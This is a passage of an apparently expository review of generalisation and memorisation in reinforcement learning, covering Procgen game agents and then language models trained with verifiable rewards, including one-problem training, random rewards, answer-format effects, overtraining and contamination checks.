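But random actions are often a poor way to explore. Suppose the goal lies at the end of ten left-or-right choices, and the correct sequence is either all left or all right. An agent that chooses at random each time will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, while one that picks a direction at random and sticks to it will succeed half the time.

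Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore. At each step, it earns a reward for reaching a screen unlike the earlier ones in the same episode:

exploration reward = log(distance from the current screen to the second most similar earlier screen)

Exploration carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. With 200 training mazes, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes, although the difference was 7.7% in another set of runs. For agents trained on the game's own reward, the score was 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the game's reward leads to one specific behaviour that an agent can memorise, whereas exploration is more varied.

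Their full method, ExpGen, also trains ten networks on the game's reward. On a new level, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten agree on it, and otherwise follows the exploration policy for a few steps. The required number varies by game and is six in Maze. A score of 10 in the table means that the agent solves every maze:

| Method, trained on 200 mazes | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
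| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Ten networks, random action if they disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Replacing exploration with random actions removed most of the gain, so the ten networks alone do not explain the gain. The comparison leaves out the random-layer method, which had scored 8.0 on new mazes in the tests by Raileanu and colleagues.

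ExpGen's gap may be smaller because the agent explores until it is close enough to the goal for the networks to agree, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the networks are better at reading new mazes. The networks probably have to choose the last steps, since the exploration policy avoids the goal, where the episode and its reward would end. An agent can therefore solve most new mazes without having learned to plan a route from the picture of the maze. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that exploration is also risky where one wrong move can do serious harm.

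### Weight penalties, dropout and random actions

The simplest remedies add a term to the training objective or some noise to the training process. Cobbe and colleagues tested several on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Without them, agents completed 99% of training levels and 80% of new ones. The researchers plotted the improvements without listing their sizes, but they gave the best settings for some methods and an overall ranking:

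| Remedy | How it works | Effect on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Adds w times the sum of the squared weights to the loss | Clear improvement, best at w = 0.0001 |
| Dropout | Switches off randomly chosen units during training | Smaller improvement, best at 10% of units |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales activity in the network using averages over a batch of screens | Clear improvement |
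| Random actions | Sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | Larger improvement than any of the above |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities over several actions | About the same as random actions |

The ranking compares agents that had unequal amounts of training. Agents with dropout, random actions or a larger entropy bonus learned more slowly, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for 512 million steps instead of 256 million. The researchers had little success combining random actions and a high entropy bonus with the other remedies, and could not explain why.

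A network may have to produce very different outputs for similar screens to store a separate answer for each level, and a weight penalty makes this harder. Random actions make a single stored sequence useless, but agents in the mazes with flipped rewards still memorised their mazes when trained with noise.

The argument from uncertainty suggests another reason why randomness helps. A policy that spreads its probabilities is less likely to repeat a failing move, so it may complete more new levels without having learned more about coins or obstacles. An experimenter can check this by scoring the agent with and without sampling, as Keshari did in Miner. If the score improves only with sampling, the agent may just be better at getting unstuck.

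None of these remedies encourages a CoinRun agent to seek the coin instead of running right, so even a generalisation gap of zero would not show that the agent had learned the concept.

### Separate networks for policy and value

In many agents, one network both chooses actions and estimates the value, the total reward still to come. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing encourages memorisation. Their example uses two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. Both begin with essentially the same scene, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one. The right action in both is to move right. But a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount of 0.999 per step, the values at the start are

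10 · 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 · 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

The network can predict these two values accurately only by telling the levels apart, for example by their backgrounds. If the policy shares these features, it may learn to depend on the background too.

Simply splitting the network in two makes training much worse, because the policy network loses the value's steadier learning signal and is left with its own noisy one. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well, a method they called DAAC. Because the advantage only compares actions with one another, it should depend less than the value on how long the level is. In a second version, IDAAC, another network is trained to predict which of two screens came first in an episode, and the policy network is trained to learn features that make this impossible.

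They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with ten runs per method. The averages below set PPO's score to 100. PPG is an earlier method that separates policy and value training to speed up learning, and prioritised level replay changes how often the agent practises each level:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Prioritised level replay | 106.7 | 128.3 |
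| DrAC, automatic choice of augmentation | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Hiding the order of events added only 1.4 points on new levels, well within the variation between runs, so most of the gain came from DAAC. In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tested agents with separate networks, where the policy network still predicted value. These agents did worse than DAAC on new levels, which supports the claim that learning to predict value harms the policy.

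PPO agents trained on more levels reportedly predicted value less accurately but did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, since the larger training set could cause both effects by itself.

The averages hide large differences between games. Zisselman and colleagues give the scores for each game, including these:

| Method | Maze, training | Maze, new | Heist, training | Heist, new | BigFish, training | BigFish, new |
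|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 9.6 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 21.5 | 18.5 |

In Maze, IDAAC cut the gap from 3.5 points to 0.8 entirely by doing worse on the training mazes; it solved no more new mazes. Someone who saw only the gap would wrongly conclude that IDAAC had nearly eliminated the memorisation.

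In BigFish, IDAAC raised the score on new levels more than sixfold. This is strong evidence that the agent learned something that works across the range of levels the generator produces. It could still be using a cue that all BigFish levels share, and detecting that would require a cue-conflict test.

LEEP's performance also varied greatly between games. Zisselman and colleagues found that it scored 3.2 on new StarPilot levels, compared with 24.9 for PPO. It scored only 5.3 on the training levels, so the small gap between its two scores reflects a failure to learn the game.

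### Choosing levels and measuring what the network knows about them

Prioritised level replay keeps the training set fixed but chooses some levels more often than others. It scores each level by the average error of the value estimates:

score of level i = average of |estimated value − actual value| over an episode

The method uses levels more often when the network's value predictions for them have larger errors. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* why this might reduce memorisation. The value of a situation in one level is its average value across all levels plus a part specific to that level. Predicting the specific part perfectly requires knowing which level it is. A very small error is therefore a sign that the network has learned to recognise the level, and the method then uses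 that level less.

Garcin and colleagues connect this to a theoretical limit on the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √(2 · D² · I / N)

Here N is the number of training levels, and D is chosen so that expected rewards always lie between −D/2 and D/2. I is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the level, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In Maze the reward is 0 or 10, so D is 20. If the agent always knew which of 200 mazes it was in, I would be ln 200, or about 5.3, and the limit on the gap would be 4.6 points. PPO's actual gap was 3.5. With 10,000 mazes, the limit would be only about 0.9 even if the agent always knew which maze it was in, because N grows much faster than ln N.

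To estimate the information, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to name the current level from the network's internal activity on a single screen. With 200 training levels, guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The averages over the Procgen games were:

| How the agent's training levels were chosen | Classifier names the right level |
|---|---|
| All equally often | 49% |
| More often if value error is high | 34% |
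| More often if the level is hard to identify | 23% |

Across games and methods, networks that held more information about which level the agent was in tended to have larger generalisation gaps (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). Choosing training levels that were hard to identify reduced the gap most, but the loss in training performance outweighed the benefit.

The effect again depended on the game. In BigFish, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to under 20%, and agents did better on new levels. In Maze, it stayed above 80% however the researchers chose the levels, and the gap barely changed. The agent sees the whole maze at once, so any network that keeps enough detail to find a route probably also keeps enough to identify the maze.

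Information about level identity in the network therefore does not prove memorisation. A network could distinguish all 20 pictures at the fork and still choose its turn by whether they show a chair. Only a test of behaviour can show which of the information detected by the classifier the policy uses. Low accuracy is also limited evidence of a concept, since a network that encoded only wall colour would be poor at telling apart the ten pictures taken in the same room.

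If a simulator can build levels from a description, another option is to generate new levels that resemble the originals. Garcin and colleagues tried this in a grid world where moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie away from it. The agent sees only its surroundings, so the concept it should learn is to follow moss and avoid lava. They started with 512 levels and trained a generative model to produce similar ones. On held-out levels, the resulting agents scored 1.25 times as much as those from the next best method. On levels with nine times the area, they succeeded more than twice as often.

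Other level generators placed moss and lava without keeping their relation to the goal. Agents trained on those levels did well on them but poorly on both the original training levels and the held-out ones. Their generalisation gap was small because they scored low on both. They had learned a different task, in which following moss was no longer useful.

### Planning agents trained on 50 levels

A planning agent can work out a route for a new level instead of relying only on learned responses. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained one such agent, Skipper, on 50 12-by-12 grid worlds. Each square had a 40% chance of containing lava, but there was always a safe path to the goal. The test worlds had lava densities from 25% to 55%.

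Skipper generates possible intermediate positions, called checkpoints, and estimates how hard it is to travel between them. It then plans a path through 12 of them. A lower-level policy carries out each stage using only selected parts of the grid. This design may make memorisation less useful, because the skill of reaching a nearby checkpoint applies in many levels.

Skipper did significantly better on the test levels than two other planning agents and an agent without planning. The agent without planning did well on its training levels but badly on the others, which suggests memorisation. Skipper did not perform optimally on its training levels, so part of its smaller gap between training and test scores may come from a lower training score, but its higher test scores are a real improvement. The version that generated new checkpoints during the episode did better than the one that kept its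 original set, probably because it could escape from a bad plan. As with ExpGen, some of the benefit comes from recovering from errors.

The tests always started the agent on the opposite side from the goal. They show that Skipper can cross unfamiliar lava fields, but an experimenter would have to move the goal to find out how much Skipper relies on the goal's usual position.

### Predicting generalisation from the weights

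Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict an agent's score on new levels from its weights alone. They trained many agents on one small maze each and 3,000 agents on 20 CoinRun levels each, then measured their scores on hundreds of new levels. One predictor read the weights directly, and another used summaries such as the variance and percentiles of the weights in each layer. The correlations between predicted and actual scores were:

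| Predictor | Mazes | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Summaries of each layer | 0.89 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between agents (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The predictors learned to estimate the score on new levels, not the generalisation gap, so they may partly detect how much an agent has learned overall. This is a particular concern in CoinRun, where each agent trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues.

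Moulin and colleagues then added the summary-based predictor to PPO's training objective, so that training also favoured weights with a high predicted score. They trained 30 agents with this change and 30 without it in each environment. On average, the agents trained with the change scored higher on new levels throughout training.

The method is little use when no more levels are available, because building the predictor required thousands of trained agents and many new levels to score them on. It would be useful if a predictor built for one game worked in another, but the summaries that best predicted the score in the mazes differed from those in CoinRun. A high predicted score also doesn't show which rule the agent has learned, because the predictor was trained on scores from ordinary levels, where an agent that runs right can score the same as one that seeks the coin.

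## Language models trained on one or a few problems

A game-playing agent usually starts with random weights and learns the game entirely from its training levels. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including a great deal of mathematics. One more problem can teach such a model very little algebra or geometry, but training on a single problem can double its score on a mathematics test.

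### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model is the agent. It observes the problem and the text it has written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). When the model finishes, the program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer does not affect the reward.

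A common algorithm for this is GRPO, a relative of PPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and GRPO gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If seven of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing.

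The baseline for a language model is the same model before RLVR, whereas for game agents it was random play. Conclusions about what the model learned from RLVR depend heavily on how well the experimenter measures that baseline.

### A problem about wind on a sail

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested how small the training set could be. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They filled each training batch with 128 copies of one problem and drew eight responses per copy, or 1,024 responses per step. They then tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on five other mathematics tests:

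| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One, about wind pressure | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| One, about geometry | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both of these | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209, including both | 73.6% | 35.9% |

In the wind problem, the pressure P on a sail is proportional to its area A and to the cube of the wind's speed V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first case gives k = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7, though the answer key gives 12.8.

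Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. The answer key was 12.8, so RLVR gave no reward for the model's usual answer, which was more accurate. To get a perfect training score, the model had to learn that this problem's answer is 12.8, which is memorisation in the sense used here. Knowing that number doesn't help with the 500 other problems in the test, so the higher test score must have another source. Correcting the key to 12.7 made little difference, with a best MATH500 score of 73.4%, compared with 74.8% for the original key.

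The researchers had found the wind problem by training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success on each varied during training. The ranking did not matter much. They trained the model on 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the list, one at a time, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong answer key, which raised the score by 18 points, and one that was too hard for the model, which raised it by 9.

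Two features of the experiment inflate the results. The researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six tests, so they used the test problems to choose the model. They did this for the large training set too, so the comparison between training sets is more reliable than the absolute scores. The training software also stores weights in a more precise number format than the original download. Saving the untrained model in that format raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%.

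### Improvement after the model has solved its only problem

The model was solving the wind problem almost every time before step 100, but its average on the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement "post-saturation generalisation".

The formula for the advantage implies that learning should stop once every response is right. Learning continued because the training objective also included an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over more tokens. This made the responses more varied, so one was occasionally wrong, and a single wrong response in a group gets a large negative advantage. Without the entropy term, the test scores improved little after about step 150.

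After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses to the wind problem, the model's solutions to it began to deteriorate. At step 1,860, the model mixed the correct calculation into a long stretch of code fragments and words from several languages. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the gibberish did not lower it. The model's solutions to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500. The overfitting was largely confined to the training problem, so an experimenter who read only the training responses would have badly misjudged the model's performance on other problems.

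This delayed improvement resembles "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to generalise much later. Grokking depends strongly on weight decay, which penalises large weights. Here, removing weight decay made almost no difference, so Wang and colleagues think the cause is different.

### Format, and skill the model already had

One explanation for the gains is that RLVR teaches the model to present an answer the checking program can read. MATH500 expects the final answer in a box, produced by a typesetting command, and the untrained model boxed an answer in only about 60% of its responses. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to see how much of the gain they could get without rewarding correct solutions to the wind problem:

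| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Wind problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Entropy term alone for 20 steps, no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for any readable answer to the wind problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for the cube root of 2,048, without the rest of the problem | 65.4% | 30.0% |
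| Reward for the keyed answer to the wind problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the average gain. The remaining 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on average required a reward for matching the answer key.

"Format" is a slightly misleading name for the larger part of the gain. When a second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in each response, it gave the untrained model 35.8%, almost the same as the automatic score, so the untrained model was not writing correct answers in the wrong place. About 40% of its responses ended in repetition, so it may often have failed to reach an answer. By step 60 it boxed an answer in 97% of responses and scored 69.8%. By step 1,860 the score had risen to 74.0% with no increase in the share of boxed answers, so better formatting is unlikely to explain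 those last four points.

The prompt control is strong evidence that the model already had much of the skill before training. Showing the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B the wind problem and a solution it had written itself raised its MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% with no change to its weights. Training on the problem raised the score to 79.2%. One worked example in a prompt can show the model what kind of response to write, but it cannot add much mathematical knowledge.

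Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a more general objection in an essay on seven papers about reinforcement learning for language models, including this one. They argue that most of the papers understate how good the models were before training, and that better prompts and settings could produce much of the improvement. Starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary a lot. Wang and colleagues measured 51.0% on MATH500, while a 2026 experiment described below measured 64.5% using different settings and a more lenient rule for reading boxed answers. The gain from one-problem training would be about 15 points instead of 28 if measured from the higher score. This comparison is rough because the lenient rule might also raise the trained model's score.

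### Exploration without reward

The entropy term alone raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, from 36.0% to 63.4%, although the model received no reward. The result is close to that of the format reward, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it has the same cause, so it may not show that exploring more varied responses improved the model's mathematics. A little extra randomness could, for instance, stop the model from repeating itself. With further training, the model's output became random and its score fell to zero.

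Exploration seems to matter more when combined with a reward. Adding the entropy term to the rest of the training objective raised the best MATH500 score from 70.8% to 74.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture, but have not directly tested, that the entropy term makes the model try new ways of solving problems, while the reward on the one training problem eliminates those that lead to mistakes.

Changing the answer key showed that the reward itself has an effect. With the wrong answer 929725 as the key, the model never earned a reward, and its best MATH500 score was 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone. With 4 as the key, also a wrong answer, the model sometimes guessed it and then learned to repeat it, and its best score was only 57.0%.

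### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took the question further by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of problems with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. Its MATH500 score before training was 49.4%:

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
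| Correct answer, one training problem only | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The researchers traced much of this to a behaviour they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution and predicts the code's output without being able to run it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its responses, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its responses.

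Shao and colleagues tested whether code was a cause of the improvement by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python.", which raised its score by 15.0 points with no training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not normally use code for these problems, by 21.6 points. The format reward, given for boxed answers, stopped helping when the researchers limited it to responses without Python. Rewarding wrong answers still helped under this restriction, so code cannot be the only habit involved.

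It is harder to see how a random reward could strengthen any habit, since it is as likely to penalise a correct response as an incorrect one, and the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, which GRPO and PPO both use to limit the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 gets no further reinforcement once it reaches 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, and results varied greatly between runs.

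Others dispute how reliable the effect is. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one run and made it worse in another, while two algorithms that follow the reward more faithfully did not change its performance. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model more confident in its output, which can leave it confident in a poor solution.

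*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, leaves the cause open. It lists clipping, contamination (the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining) and the strength of the model as possible causes. The last explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, so such a model is more likely to improve overall. The review also notes that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest more recent than the models.

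*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the best-controlled evidence that earlier training matters. It compares two versions of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens. Both then learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so neither the quality of the responses nor luck in the rewards can explain why the outcomes differed.

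### Results for other models

Wang and colleagues trained several other models on the wind problem. The scores are averages over the six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before RLVR | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
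| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had already been trained further to follow instructions. It started at 35.6%, about where one-problem training left the original model, and gained only 1.5 points from one-problem training. One-problem training may therefore have drawn out much the same skill as the developers' later training.

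Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem raised its score by 1.5 points, and training it on 1,209 problems raised it by 2.3, so the larger set helped only slightly more. Training was also unstable, with scores starting to fall before step 200 in almost every run. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model, training on one problem was clearly worse than training on the full set, but training on 16 problems came within about a point of it.

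Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem training on ten models. It consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve Llama or OLMo models. Training with random or wrong rewards followed the same pattern. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, or even harmed it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capability. If a new training method works only on Qwen models, its gains may therefore come more from those models than from the method.

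### Few-problem results from 2026

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tested whether one mathematics problem could improve a model in other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 140 steps on a single problem and tested it on mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other fields:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Biology | Average of all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
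| None | 20.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| One prealgebra problem in the prompt, no training | 22.3% | 40.3% | 19.4% |
| Training on about 8,000 problems | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| Training on 1,389 selected problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| Training on one prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| Training on one geometry problem | 15.5% | 55.1% | 23.8% |

The model cannot have learned biology from a geometry problem, especially one that lowered its mathematics score. Many of the test questions are multiple choice, and 5.1% is below the 10% expected from guessing among even ten options. The untrained model was probably failing to give answers in a form the checking program could read.

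Li and colleagues also had language models write a problem that combined biology, chemistry and physics, and training on it improved the model more than training on any natural problem did. The task is to find how many photons of 400-nanometre light would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The answer key gives 2. By the problem's own figures, the bonds need 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5, so the strict answer is 3. As with the sail problem, the model improved even though the answer key was slightly wrong.

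Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain outside mathematics can come from answer format, comparing four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after ordinary RLVR on mathematics. The average gain on multiple-choice tests in other subjects was 22.5 points when public programs read the answers. It was 4.0 points when Lyu's program, which accepted an answer either in a box or in plain text, read the same responses, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. These figures cover only the comparisons that showed a clear gain and in which Lyu's program could read enough of the answers from both before and after training. Including every comparison in which the score changed lowers the share to 75%. Before RLVR, the models had mostly stated their answers in the text, and training moved them into the box. Format accounted for almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter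 model trained with a different method, so the share has to be measured for each model and test.

In another experiment, reported in *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Better formatting could explain very little of this gain, because only 1.8% of the untrained model's responses had sound reasoning and a badly formatted answer. The share with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Most of the improvement required only 1,000 training prompts. The content of the prompts mattered little, since training on ordinary conversation with a learned measure of response quality raised the score to 79.2%. This suggests that RLVR made the model use its existing skill more reliably, regardless of what the prompts were about.

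*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) also reports near-optimal results from few examples. Its method picks one problem for each training batch, but the problem can change from batch to batch, so the method mainly saves computation.

### Overtraining on a larger set

Training on thousands of problems does not prevent overfitting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). Success on the training problems and on MATH500 rose together for the first five epochs. Success on the training problems then climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while the MATH500 score stayed near 72%.

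The model wrote eight responses per problem in each epoch, so it reached this point after about 40 attempts at each problem. The further eight-point gain in training success did not carry over to new problems. This widening generalisation gap is a sign of memorisation, as it is in games, although here the held-out score levelled off rather than fell.

A score based on one attempt per problem can hide another change. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

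pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample has a probability p = 1/8 of being correct, pass@1 is 12.5%, pass@8 is about 66%, and pass@256 is about 1.4 parts in 10¹⁵ below 100%. Researchers use pass@k with a large k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all, and pass@1 to measure how reliably it solves them.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and zero, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this on MATH500:

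| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

They attribute the damage to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The model's most likely solutions are sampled and rewarded most often, which makes them even more likely and reduces the probability of other approaches that might have worked on harder problems. The share of training problems on which at least seven of eight responses were right grew from 16.0% to 64.3% during training. On two harder tests, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

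Chen and colleagues argue that one success in eight attempts leaves almost no room to improve pass@256. That is true if the chance of success per attempt, p, is 1/8, but a single success can also be luck. With p = 0.01, pass@256 would be about 92%. Using a training method that allows for this uncertainty, they still estimate that about 97% of the possible benefit lies in problems with no successes in eight attempts.

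Training only on those problems raised pass@256 above that of the untrained model on two difficult tests. During ordinary RLVR, some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell. These results are the best evidence here that RLVR can extend what a model is able to solve. They do not establish that the model learned a new skill, because training may have made rare solutions common enough to appear in 256 attempts. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

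Stopping early preserved much of the variety. With a related training method, a model's pass@256 on one of the harder tests was 80.9% before training, 79.4% after five epochs and 77.9% after 20. Its pass@1 on that test was lower after five epochs (36.0%) than after 20 (38.9%). Someone who needs one reliable answer might therefore train for longer than someone who can check many attempts, but the training score is a poor guide to when to stop in either case.

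## Checking a language model for memorised problems

A held-out problem may already be in a language model's pretraining data, which comes largely from the web, including code repositories where people store test problems next to their official solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make a memorised answer look like success on a new problem. An experimenter can rule it out for a game agent by testing the agent on levels generated from new seeds.

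Outsiders usually can't check the training data directly. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* that many developers release only the final model, without the base version or the list of RLVR problems. Most checks therefore look for signs of memorisation in the model's output.

### Partial prompts

The simplest check is to give the model the beginning of a test problem and see whether it writes the rest. One MATH500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Given the same words, Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

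The researchers cut every problem in several tests at 60% or 80% of its length and counted exact completions:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 55.4% | 4.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
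| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The first figure is hard to explain without memorisation. Given only the first 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly.

A model can sometimes complete a problem exactly because the last few words are predictable, not because it memorised the problem. AIME 2025 is newer than both models, yet when given 80% of the text, one model completed five of its 30 problems exactly and the other completed three. The test therefore needs a shorter prompt, a second model and a recent set of problems for comparison. A model can also get a right answer by luck. Llama used faulty reasoning on a partial prompt from AIME 2025 but was marked correct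 because the program compared only the final number.

The 54.6% is not the share of MATH500 that Qwen solves from memory, because a model that has memorised a question may still work out the answer when given the whole question. A model that can't complete the text may still have been trained on a translated or reworded version of the problem. But the 54.6% result means that MATH500 was a poor choice of held-out test for the Qwen models, including those trained on one problem or with random rewards.

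### Freshly generated problems

A program can generate problems that did not exist when the model was trained, much as a level generator makes new levels for a game. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used such a program to build arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. A model that has not memorised the answers should become less accurate as the number of steps grows, and this happened with the usual chat format.

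The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems, tested it on 300 others, and repeated the experiment for problems of 5 and 10 steps. The answers have long decimals, which the model almost never matched exactly, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

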